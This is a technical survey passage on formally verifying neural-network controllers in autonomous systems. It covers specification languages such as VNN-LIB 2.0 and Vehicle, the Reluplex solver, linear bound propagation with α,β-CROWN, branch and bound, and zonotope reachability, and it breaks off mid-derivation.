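# Formal verification of autonomous systems with machine-learning components: tools, competitions and benchmarks

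## Learned controllers and what it means to verify them

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Programmers and chip designers have used it for decades. Applying it to autonomous systems (robots, vehicles and aircraft that sense, decide and act with little or no human control) is newer, and it is harder because many of these systems now contain neural networks. A neural network's behaviour comes from training on data, and the trained network consists of tables of numbers rather than the readable instructions of an ordinary program. A component whose behaviour comes from training is called a learned component.

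### The loop

An autonomous system works in a loop. Sensors take measurements, perception software turns them into a description of the surroundings, a planner chooses what to do next, and a controller computes commands for the motors, rudders or brakes. The commands move the physical car, aircraft or robot arm, which control engineers call the plant and describe with equations. The plant's motion changes what the sensors measure next. The controller and plant, interacting over time, form the closed loop.

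Neural networks can be used at any of the software stages. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its networks detect objects in sonar images, and other software handles the planning. The small racing car in *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) has no separate stages, and a single network computes the steering angle from a laser scanner's (LiDAR) distance readings. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have more recently begun to use foundation models, the very large general-purpose networks behind chatbots and image interpreters, for perception, reasoning and planning.

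A car that keeps its distance from the one ahead shows the loop at its plainest. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, include it among twelve test problems for verification tools. Ten times a second a small network receives five numbers: the speed the driver has set, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead, and the difference between the two speeds. It returns one number, the commanded acceleration c. The plant consists of two cars, each with a position, a speed v and an acceleration a. Position changes at the rate v, speed changes at the rate a, and acceleration obeys

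rate of change of a = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

so the real acceleration follows the command with a lag, and air drag takes a little off. The car ahead suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the distance must never fall below 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' travel at the following car's own speed, which at 30 metres per second makes 52 metres.

### What a network computes, and why testing falls short

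Each step inside the network is simple. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The commonest choice is ReLU, the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer i turns the list of numbers zᵢ₋₁ into

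zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where Wᵢ holds the weights, bᵢ the constants, and σ is the nonlinear function. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons. Training sets the weights; after that the network is a fixed formula, and a long one.

Testing such a formula on many inputs cannot cover every case, because the starting conditions in the test problem are ranges of real numbers: 90 to 110 metres for the position of the car ahead, 32 to 32.2 metres per second for its speed, and similar ranges for the car behind. Trying every combination of 100 values from each of the four ranges takes 100 million simulations and still leaves gaps between the values.

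Tests can miss failures in gaps like these. A network with three ReLU neurons can compute a function of one input that is zero everywhere except for a spike, of any height, between 0.5001 and 0.5009. Testing every thousandth from 0 to 1 would give zero all 1,001 times and miss the spike. Training is unlikely to produce such a neat function, but real networks do have narrow failures. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a well-trained network misclassify it. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

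### Specifications, verifiers and reachable sets

Proving something about all inputs at once requires a specification, or property, that states what must hold. For a network f, it usually has the form that Liu and colleagues give: for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, meaning a concrete input (or, for a moving system, a concrete starting state) for which the property fails.

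A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always correctly decides whether the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness requires more computing time, and many tools sacrifice some of it for speed.

Many verifiers work by computing a reachable set. For a network, this is the set of all outputs that the inputs in X can produce. For a robot or vehicle, it is the set of all states the machine can be in at a given time, starting from a given set of states. If the reachable set contains no dangerous state, the machine is safe in the model. Computing the exact set often takes too much time or memory, and for general systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion, no algorithm can always determine what is reachable. Tools therefore compute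 an over-approximation, a simpler set that is sure to contain the exact one and may contain more.

A network with two neurons illustrates this drawback. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). One of the two terms is always zero, so y is the absolute value of x and lies between 0 and 1. A quick tool bounds each neuron separately, finds that each lies between 0 and 1, and adds these bounds to conclude that y lies between 0 and 2. That is true but loose, because bounding the neurons separately ignores the fact that they are never both positive. Suppose someone wants to prove that y never exceeds a limit, and tries A = 0.5, B = 1.5 and C = 2.5.

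```
output y             0         1         2         3
true outputs         |=========|
over-approximation   |===================|
limits to prove           A         B         C
```

The whole over-approximation lies below C, which proves that the true outputs do too. The over-approximation extends past both A and B, even though y can exceed A but never B. An over-approximation can therefore prove safety, but an overlap with the dangerous region is inconclusive. Proving danger requires an actual counterexample, such as x = 0.7, which breaks limit A. Proving that y never exceeds B requires a tighter set, and treating x below zero and x above zero as separate cases gives the exact one here.

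Working tools follow the same logic. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe *NNV*, a verifier whose over-approximate mode can answer only "safe" or "uncertain". In their cruise-control study, the tool followed an uncertain result by simulating from 1,000 random starting states. If any run broke the safety rule, the answer became "unsafe", and otherwise it was "unknown". *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) states this trade as two theorems about a tool named DeepNNC. The tool is sound because a user can interrupt the computation at any moment and still have a valid over-approximation, but it is complete only as the excess shrinks to zero.

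### Where the field came from

Much of this reasoning is older than the networks it is now applied to. In 1969 Hoare proposed a notation for claims about programs, "if P holds before the program runs, Q holds after it", and in 1977 Pnueli applied temporal logic, with its operator for "always", to the same task. Around 1992 researchers extended such reasoning to hybrid systems, models that combine a computer's discrete steps with continuous physical motion. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a theorem prover from this tradition that has been applied to ground robots, railways and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Adversarial examples gave people a reason to want proofs about networks too, and a set of small collision-avoidance networks, ACAS Xu, became an early test case. Two annual competitions now compare the tools. VNN-COMP, held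 since 2020, covers networks on their own. A category of ARCH-COMP covers networks in closed loop and ran for the eighth time in 2026.

### From the network to the machine

The easiest questions concern the network alone. For the cruise controller, one might ask whether it always commands braking when the gap is under 40 metres and the car ahead is slower. The answer depends only on the network's formula and involves no physics, so it does not settle whether the car keeps its distance. Even if the network passes this test, the braking could be too weak or come too late. The network could also fail only at combinations of speed and distance that the car never reaches, in which case the failure is harmless.

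Once the network is back in the loop with a model of the plant, verification has to cover the system's behaviour over time. The cruise controller acts 50 times in five seconds. Each command changes the next set of inputs, and any extra states that the over-approximation includes at one step become part of the starting set for the next. Analysing the physics can also be harder than analysing the network. When Ivanov and colleagues verified their racing car, the network took roughly a tenth of the computing time, and most of the rest went on the car's motion and on working out which wall each laser ray would hit.

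A car's owner wants to know whether it will keep its distance on a real road. No verifier can answer that, because its input is always a description of the machine. Ivanov and colleagues are among the few who have tested verified controllers on a real car. They trained twelve controllers that each used 21 laser rays. For seven of them, their tool proved that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds in a model of a hallway with a right-angled turn. They then ran every controller in a real hallway of the same dimensions, ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unmodified. In the unmodified hallway, one of the seven verified controllers hit a wall in all ten runs and another in eight. The other five each completed nine of their ten runs without hitting a wall.

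The proofs were correct, but the model did not include laser rays that bounce away from shiny surfaces. Such reflections can make the scanner register open space where there is a wall.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving in the covered hallway, where the model is nearly right, but their table is weak evidence that a proof picks out the better controllers. The seven verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs, and the five for which the tool found no proof were safe in 45 of 50, which is nearly the same rate. This is unsurprising, because a missing proof meant that the tool had run out of time or crashed, and the controller may still have been safe. The experiment does provide good evidence that a mostly accurate model predicts how the real car behaves.

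### A proof concerns a model

Every proof in this field concerns equations for the plant, a formula for the network and a written property, and it applies to the machine only as far as these match it. Platzer distinguishes building the model right, which a proof can establish, from building the right model, which it can't. His example is a bouncing ball. His prover can show that a ball dropped from a certain height never rises above it. If someone renames the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car", the proof still holds, but it doesn't make any car safer. The model is poor even for balls, because it assumes that a bounce loses no speed, which keeps the notation simple.

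Small errors in a model can change a verification result. Tran and colleagues trained a cruise-control network on a linear model of two cars, without friction, and considered a car ahead that brakes hard. Their tool proved the linear model safe when that car started at 29 to 30 metres per second. They then added a friction term with the coefficient 0.0001, keeping the network and the requirement the same, and every case they checked came out unsafe. This is surprising, as they note, because at 30 metres per second the term contributes only 0.09 to an equation in which the braking command contributes 10. Friction may not be the whole explanation, since the linear model also moved in steps of a tenth of a second, while the model with friction moved continuously.

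Verification algorithms mostly reason about an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes borderline cases in which this rounding decides whether a counterexample counts.

More proof cannot close the gap between a model and the real machine. As *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains, only measurements can show whether a model faithfully represents the controls, the actuators and the environment. Measurements can also improve the model. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) learned a model of LiDAR noise from real scans and verified the same type of racing car against it. The new proof is more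 useful than the old one, but it still depends on new hallways producing the same kind of noise as those already scanned.

The property can also be wrong, even when the model is right. Zheng and colleagues argue that verified facts about a learned component give practical assurance only when someone has connected them to the requirements of the whole system. Much of that work remains for the cruise-control rule, which covers only five seconds and a single car ahead that brakes in one particular way. It does not cover a third car cutting in between the two, and a controller that responded by stopping dead in the fast lane would satisfy it.

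## Stating the property to be proved

Engineers state requirements in words, which must be translated into constraints on numbers before a verifier can check them. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke et al., 2024) illustrates this with a small example. A car drives along a straight road, 6 metres wide, in a varying crosswind. At each time step, a neural network receives the current and previous sensor readings, s₁ and s₀, of the car's position relative to the centre line. It returns c, a change in the car's sideways speed. The car must never leave the road, provided that the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres.

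A little algebra turns this into a demand on the network alone. If p₁ and p₀ are the car's true current and previous positions, the model puts its next position at

p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + (shift in wind speed)

The network has only readings to go on, and replacing 2p₁ − p₀ by 2s₁ − s₀ introduces an error of up to 0.75 metres. The wind can add another metre. The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre, which leaves 1.25 metres for everything else, so the network must satisfy this:

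if s₀ and s₁ both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then −1.25 < c + 2s₁ − s₀ < 1.25

The input limit is 3.25 because a car within 3 metres of the centre can produce readings that large. The question is now about a single formula that includes neither the wind nor the passage of time. If the answer is yes, a car that is on the road at two successive positions will also be on the road at every later position.

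### Describing the counterexample

Other properties need no physics. Local robustness means that small changes to one given input do not change the network's answer, or change it only slightly. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it for a network f and an input x̂ as

for every x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

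where the bars measure distance and ε and δ are small constants. For a classifier, the usual demand is that the winning class stays the same. Take a network with two inputs and three classes that puts the input (0.40, 0.70) in class 0, and let each input vary by 0.05. The property is then: if 0.35 ≤ X0 ≤ 0.45 and 0.65 ≤ X1 ≤ 0.75, then Y0 > Y1 and Y0 > Y2, where the Ys are the scores of the classes.

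The verification competition VNN-COMP turns this round. Its specification files describe the counterexample, so the file for this property keeps the input limits and negates the conclusion:

```
; inputs within 0.05 of (0.40, 0.70)
(assert (>= X0 0.35))
(assert (<= X0 0.45))
(assert (>= X1 0.65))
(assert (<= X1 0.75))

; class 1 or class 2 scores at least as high as class 0
(assert (or (>= Y1 Y0) (>= Y2 Y0)))
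```

The answer "sat" (satisfiable) means such an input exists and the property fails. "Unsat" means none exists, which proves the property. The convention comes from general-purpose logic solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of constraints. It makes mistakes easy because the user has to negate the property by hand. If the user wrote "and" instead of "or" in the last line, the tool would look for an input at which both other classes score at least as high as class 0, and an unsat answer would not prove robustness.

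The file is written in VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries, and contains only the constraints. The network is in a second file, in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that the common machine-learning frameworks can write. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes an ONNX file as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as matrix multiplication, addition or ReLU, and whose edges carry arrays of numbers from one operation to the next. It counts 193 operators. Because the network has its own file, a verifier can work on the same file that a product would run.

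### The limits of VNN-LIB 1.0

The first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, and each team wrote its own parser. Ladner and colleagues report that these parsers differed subtly in what they accepted. The format also had no types, so users could not specify in a query whether the verifier should reason about exact real numbers or the rounded ones that a computer uses. Files grew with the network. Cordeiro and colleagues show a robustness query for a network with 792 inputs that takes a couple of thousand lines to express the single line of mathematics above.

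The most restrictive limit for users was that a query could refer to only one network, applied once. Many reasonable requirements involve two applications. For example, the cruise controller from the previous section might be required never to command a lower acceleration when the gap to the car ahead is longer and everything else is equal, which means comparing the network's outputs for two inputs. An engineer who has compressed a network to fit a small chip may want to check that its outputs stay close to those of the original, which involves two networks.

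Users worked around this by moving part of the specification into the network. To compare two networks, they could merge both into one ONNX file, add a node that subtracts one output from the other, and ask for limits on the difference. Alberti and colleagues automate this trick. Their example is the requirement

nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0

which feeds one network's output into another and does arithmetic on both sides. Their software builds a third network that computes the whole left-hand side, so the query shrinks to nn₃(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0. Two competition benchmarks, ml4acopf and LinearizeNN, also have constraints built into their networks. The first concerns power grids, and Ladner and colleagues list trigonometric functions among its operations. These are unusual in a neural network but normal in the equations for alternating current.

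In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to merging. A verifier that receives one large graph can't detect that it contains two copies of the same network, so it can't reuse the bounds computed for one copy on the other. The merged file also differs from the one that will run in the product, so merging loses the main advantage of keeping the network and query separate.

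### VNN-LIB 2.0

The new version, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and a type system, and its developers have checked the definition for internal consistency in a proof assistant. A query now begins by declaring its networks. After a line with the version number, the cruise-control requirement could look like this, with the gap as the fourth of the five inputs (counting starts at 0):

```
(declare-network near
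  (declare-input A real [1,5])
  (declare-output P real [1,1]))
(declare-network far
  (equal-to near)
  (declare-input B real [1,5])
  (declare-output Q real [1,1]))

(assert (> B[0,3] A[0,3]))
(assert (and (== A[0,0] B[0,0]) (== A[0,1] B[0,1])
             (== A[0,2] B[0,2]) (== A[0,4] B[0,4])))
(assert (< Q[0,0] P[0,0]))
```

The line "equal-to near" means that both declarations refer to the same ONNX file, so the verifier can share bounds between them. A similar keyword, "isomorphic-to", is for networks with the same structure but different weights. Queries can also constrain values inside a network. The type "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding, so its answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. To avoid this risk, an author can declare the computer's own number type instead.

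Sources differ on whether nonlinear arithmetic is new. Ladner and colleagues list it among the additions. Roy and colleagues state that the arithmetic operations are the same as in version 1.0, but elsewhere list nonlinear arithmetic among the advanced features that tools need not support. Either way, the written grammar now allows a query to multiply two variables, which is needed for a rule about braking distance because that distance grows with the square of the speed.

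VNN-LIB queries refer to networks stored in ONNX, which has no formal semantics, meaning no exact mathematical definition of what each operator computes. Its documentation for convolution, the basic operation of image networks, amounts to one vague sentence, quoted by Cordeiro and colleagues. A working group has been preparing a precise definition of a subset of ONNX since 2024 but had announced no release date by 2026. Roy and colleagues work around the problem by listing what any network format must supply and defining VNN-LIB in terms of that list. This makes the query language exact, but a query's full meaning is still only as exact as the definitions of the network's operators.

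Adoption has been quick. In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions, and four of the six in the extended track came only in the new one. Those four include a nonlinear cruise-control benchmark and two that build on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The organisers plan to drop version 1.0 next year.

### The embedding gap

Cordeiro and colleagues see the troubles of VNN-LIB as part of a larger problem, which is that researchers have focused on verification algorithms and treated the languages for stating properties as secondary. The same property is needed in training (because networks often fail to learn it from data alone), in the verifier, and in any proof about the surrounding system. People write it out separately for each, in different notations, and nothing guarantees that the versions agree. Cordeiro and colleagues propose a language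 in which an engineer writes the property once and a compiler generates the other versions. None of the eight existing tools they compared had all five features they consider necessary. The mismatches they describe are real, but several of them develop such languages themselves, so the paper is partly a case for their own approach.

The embedding gap is the clearest of these. It is the gap between the quantities that an engineer means and the numbers in the network's input vector. Networks learn best from inputs of similar size, so software usually rescales the measurements first. In the crosswind example it adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8. The limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the condition c + 2s₁ − s₀ < 1.25 becomes

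c + 16x₁ − 8x₀ < 5.25

where x₁ and x₀ are the rescaled readings. An expert on vehicle safety could check the first version but would struggle to recognise the second. If someone slips while converting, the verifier will correctly prove the wrong property.

Rescaling is the easy case because it loses no information. Inputs with no natural numerical form are harder. A yes-or-no switch might enter the network as 0 or 1, and because checking each setting separately takes more computation, people commonly verify the property over the whole range from 0 to 1. A proof over that range covers both real settings, but a counterexample may occur at a value the switch cannot take, such as 0.97.

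Vehicle is a specification language designed to close this gap. The engineer writes the property in metres and includes the rescaling in the specification. The compiler then produces a penalty for training, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for a proof assistant. The statement can be used in a larger proof that also covers the road and the wind. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the larger proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again. *Vancomycert* (2026) applies Vehicle to a network that controls drug delivery, with properties in clinical units and each patient's details supplied as parameters.

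Alberti and colleagues put more emphasis on choice of verifier in their platform, CAISAR, which translates one specification for nine tools. CAISAR handles rescaling by adding nodes to the network. They tested the effect on verification with ten ACAS Xu properties, once with rescaled numbers and once in the original physical units. The verifier PyRAT proved six of the ten with rescaled numbers but only two in physical units, running out of time on the rest. Another verifier, nnenum, was hardly slower in physical units but crashed on three properties. A Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties that hold.

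Being able to state a property therefore does not mean that a verifier can prove it. When Alberti and colleagues used CAISAR to state that two networks give nearly equal outputs, every verifier they tried timed out. Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle does not enlarge the class of properties that Marabou can verify. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, for instance, and Vehicle responds to other constraints with an error message that explains what went wrong. Better specification languages mainly protect against proving the wrong property, which no improvement in the verifier can do.

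### Properties over time

VNN-LIB has no notion of time, while most requirements for a moving machine do. Temporal logic supplies it with operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, adds time limits and applies the operators to quantities that vary continuously. With d for the gap to the car ahead and v for the following car's speed, the rule from the cruise-control test problem is □[0,5] (d ≥ 10 + 1.4v): at every moment of the first five seconds, the gap is long enough. A more forgiving rule for ordinary traffic might be

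□[0,60] ( d < 10 + 1.4v → ◇[0,3] d ≥ 10 + 1.4v )

The formula requires that, whenever the gap to the car in front is too short during the first minute, it becomes long enough again within three seconds. The formula needs a deadline because no finite test could refute a requirement that the gap recover "eventually". A car that hit the one in front and then dropped back within three seconds would satisfy the formula, so a second rule has to forbid collisions.

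Signal temporal logic also gives each run a score. For the simple rule, this is the smallest value of d − 10 − 1.4v over the five seconds, in metres. A positive score means the car kept the rule by that margin. A program can look for a counterexample by searching for starting states that make the score negative.

Proving a temporal property takes more than one query about the network. One way is to compute the closed loop's reachable set step by step, which usually works only for a limited period. The other is to find a condition on a single step that implies the temporal property, as in the crosswind example. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) completes that proof in four proof assistants, showing that the car in the model never leaves the road, with no time limit. People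 still have to find the single-step condition, which may be the hardest part for a more complicated machine.

Tools can generate such formulas, so engineers need not write them by hand. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for grasping space debris. Its developers wrote the arm's 20 requirements in a restricted form of English, which a tool named FRET translates into temporal logic.

### Requirements without a formula

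None of these languages can express "detect every pedestrian", because that would require defining the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody has a formula for that set. If one existed, there would be little need to train a network. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the inputs a network will receive in operation also have no precise mathematical definition in most cases. The usual substitute is a small region around each image in the training data.

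This explains why so much research in the field focuses on local robustness. Alberti and colleagues observe that it stays well defined for images and text, where specifying the correct answer is often impractical or impossible. But it is a poor substitute for the original requirement, since a network that answered "no pedestrian" to every image would be perfectly robust. Robustness around one photograph of a pedestrian also does not guarantee that the network will recognize a different pedestrian, or the same one in the rain.

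A classifier that gives more than one answer cannot be robust around every possible input, because its answer must change somewhere, and near that boundary a tiny change in the input alters the result. Some researchers therefore require stability only where the network is confident, which allows the answer to change close to the boundary. This property is more sensible, but it still does not require the network to recognise pedestrians correctly.

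## Proving properties of a neural network on its own

A network of ReLU neurons consists of linear pieces. Each neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise, and fixing which neurons are on turns the whole network into one linear formula. Linear programming, the standard technique for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can then quickly determine whether any allowed input breaks the property.

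Verification is difficult because there can be so many on/off patterns. Some neurons are always on or always off for the allowed inputs, but n undecided neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. For 300 undecided neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid examining most of the patterns.

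### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues wanted to verify neural networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had computed a table of the best manoeuvre for each situation, but the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore replaced it with 45 small networks of 300 ReLU neurons each, which take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had tested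 the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a classic method for linear programming. Simplex starts from a guess and repairs the violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex treats each neuron's input and output as two separate variables, allows their values to be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies in the same way. It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five repairs have failed to last.

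The paper's worked example has the same equations as the absolute-value network from the first section, y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The solver must determine whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every variable at zero, which makes the output too low, so it raises the output to 0.5. Because the output is the sum of the two neurons, the first neuron's output also rises to 0.5. That neuron now breaks the ReLU rule because its input is still zero. The solver raises this input to 0.5, which makes x 0.5 as well, and the second neuron then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs zero. Every constraint now holds, so the solver has found an answer without splitting anything.

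The solver also tightens the range of each variable as it goes, which often settles neurons without a split. Katz and colleagues found that the solver often had to split only about 10% of the neurons, because the tighter ranges settled the rest.

Reluplex checked ten properties. Two of them say that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested. Another concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this one for 41 networks, which took about four and a half days of computing in total, and timed out on the other four. A related property says that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option in similar conditions, and it failed for 35 networks. These failures later turned out to be acceptable because the networks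 are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property was stricter than necessary.

Mixed-integer programming is the other classic exact method. It gives each undecided neuron an extra variable d that can only be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, its output a must satisfy

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u·d,  a ≤ z − l(1 − d)

Setting d to 1 forces a = z, and setting it to 0 forces a = 0. A general-purpose optimiser can then search for a solution. Katz and colleagues tried Gurobi, one such optimiser, on eight simple problems about the aircraft networks, with a four-hour limit on each. It solved three within a second or so and timed out on the other five, all of which required splitting. Of the four general-purpose logic solvers they tried, two solved two problems each and two solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest.

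The aircraft networks have been a standard test ever since. VNN-COMP checks four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for 186 queries in total. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per query, and Ladner and colleagues report that three tools decided every one, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Modern tools run on much faster hardware than Reluplex did, but they also rely far more on bounds that are quick to compute.

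### Interval and linear bounds

A small network shows how bounds work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. The true maximum is 2, so the property holds.

Interval bounds are the simplest kind. The tool works layer by layer and bounds each neuron separately, as in the absolute-value example. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound does not prove the property, because the method ignores the fact that raising x₂ increases x₁ + x₂ but decreases x₁ − x₂.

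Linear relaxation preserves some of that information by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For a neuron whose input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so the line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2

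Because x₂ cancels out, y is at most 3. That is better than 4 but still not a proof.

A verifier also needs lines that bound the ReLU from below, for example when a neuron enters the output with a negative weight. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 does this, and the best α depends on the rest of the network. The function max(0, x) − x/2, for instance, is never negative for x between −1 and 1. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.5, but setting it to 0.5 gives 0.

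Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, use gradient ascent to find good slopes, repeatedly adjusting each one in the direction that improves the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early can make the bound less precise but not incorrect. This method is now called α-CROWN, after an earlier method named CROWN.

The calculation runs backwards through the network, starting from the output. It replaces each neuron in the last layer with one of its lines, multiplies by the weights, and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. The resulting linear formula is easy to maximize, because its largest value occurs with each input at one end of its range. Training a network uses much the same operations, so the calculation runs well on graphics processors (GPUs).

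A linear-programming solver could do the same job using two lower lines at once, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. With the upper line, they form a triangle, the same region that the mixed-integer encoding gives if d may take any value between 0 and 1. For given ranges [l, u], no choice of slopes gives a tighter bound than the solver's, but solvers are slow and hard to run on a GPU. Xu and colleagues found that their method could still give tighter bounds overall, because it simultaneously improves the ranges in the earlier layers, which the solver treats as fixed.

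### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. In the example, it might start with the first neuron. If it is off, only the second neuron contributes, and its upper line gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. If the first neuron is on, its output is exactly x₁ + x₂, but adding the second neuron's upper line still gives a bound of 3, so the verifier has to split the second neuron too, but only in this case.

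| Case | y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 2 |
| Both neurons on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| First on, second off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |

All three bounds are below 2.5, which proves the property. A full enumeration would have needed four cases. The difference is small here but grows quickly with the number of neurons, because a proof for a case with only a few fixed neurons covers every combination of the others.

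A verifier can end up with far fewer cases to check if it chooses well which neuron to split next. One common rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. A more careful version computes the actual bounds for the few splits with the highest estimates before choosing.

A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and 0.5 gives upper bounds of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, which also proves the property. This can work well for networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, which have five. But an image has thousands of inputs, so halving the range of one pixel barely changes the bounds. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

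Splitting a neuron adds a constraint to each case, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 when the first neuron is off, but the backward calculation in bound propagation ignores this constraint and maximizes over the whole range of inputs. Suppose that in some larger network the upper bound for this case is 2x₁ + x₂. Its largest value is 3, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, but that point violates the constraint.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this by adding a multiple of the constraint to the bound:

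2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂), with β ≥ 0

Inside the case, x₁ + x₂ is never positive, so the added term is never negative and the expression is still a valid upper bound. Its largest value is 3 for β = 0 and 2 for β = 0.5. For β = 1 it is 1, which is the true maximum of 2x₁ + x₂ within the case. Each split neuron has its own β, which the tool tunes along with the slopes α by gradient ascent.

The same terms help with cases that contain no inputs. If one neuron receives x and another receives x − 0.5, the first cannot be off while the second is on. A method that ignores the constraints will still compute a bound for this empty case, and if the bound is too loose, further splitting may never tighten it enough. Xu and colleagues pointed out that this makes branch and bound incomplete, and used a linear-programming solver to detect empty cases. With multipliers, the two constraints add −βx + β(x − 0.5)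 = −0.5β to the upper bound. Raising β lowers the bound without limit, so the tool can rule the case out.

On a commonly used set of image problems, Wang and colleagues' method was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programming. It became the core of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that placed first in VNN-COMP 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes the developers' description of an extension that discards parts of a case once it has proved them safe and tightens the bounds on the rest. The developers say it more than halved problem size and running time on one set of networks from control engineering. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming, after computing tight ranges for each neuron.

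The 2026 competition results give a rough measure of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties of the aircraft networks.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Other tools compute a network's reachable set rather than a bound on one quantity. They need a set representation that is easy to propagate through the layers.

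A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own variable between −1 and 1. Passing it through a layer's weights is exact, because multiplying the centre and directions by the weights gives another zonotope. A ReLU bends the set if the neuron is undecided, meaning its input can range from l < 0 to u > 0. The tool then encloses the ReLU's graph between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), and represents the gap between them with a new direction and variable.

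In the example, let e₁ and e₂ stand for the two inputs. The first neuron then becomes (e₁ + e₂)/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e₃ and the second (e₁ − e₂)/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e₄. Their sum is

y = e₁ + 1 + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄

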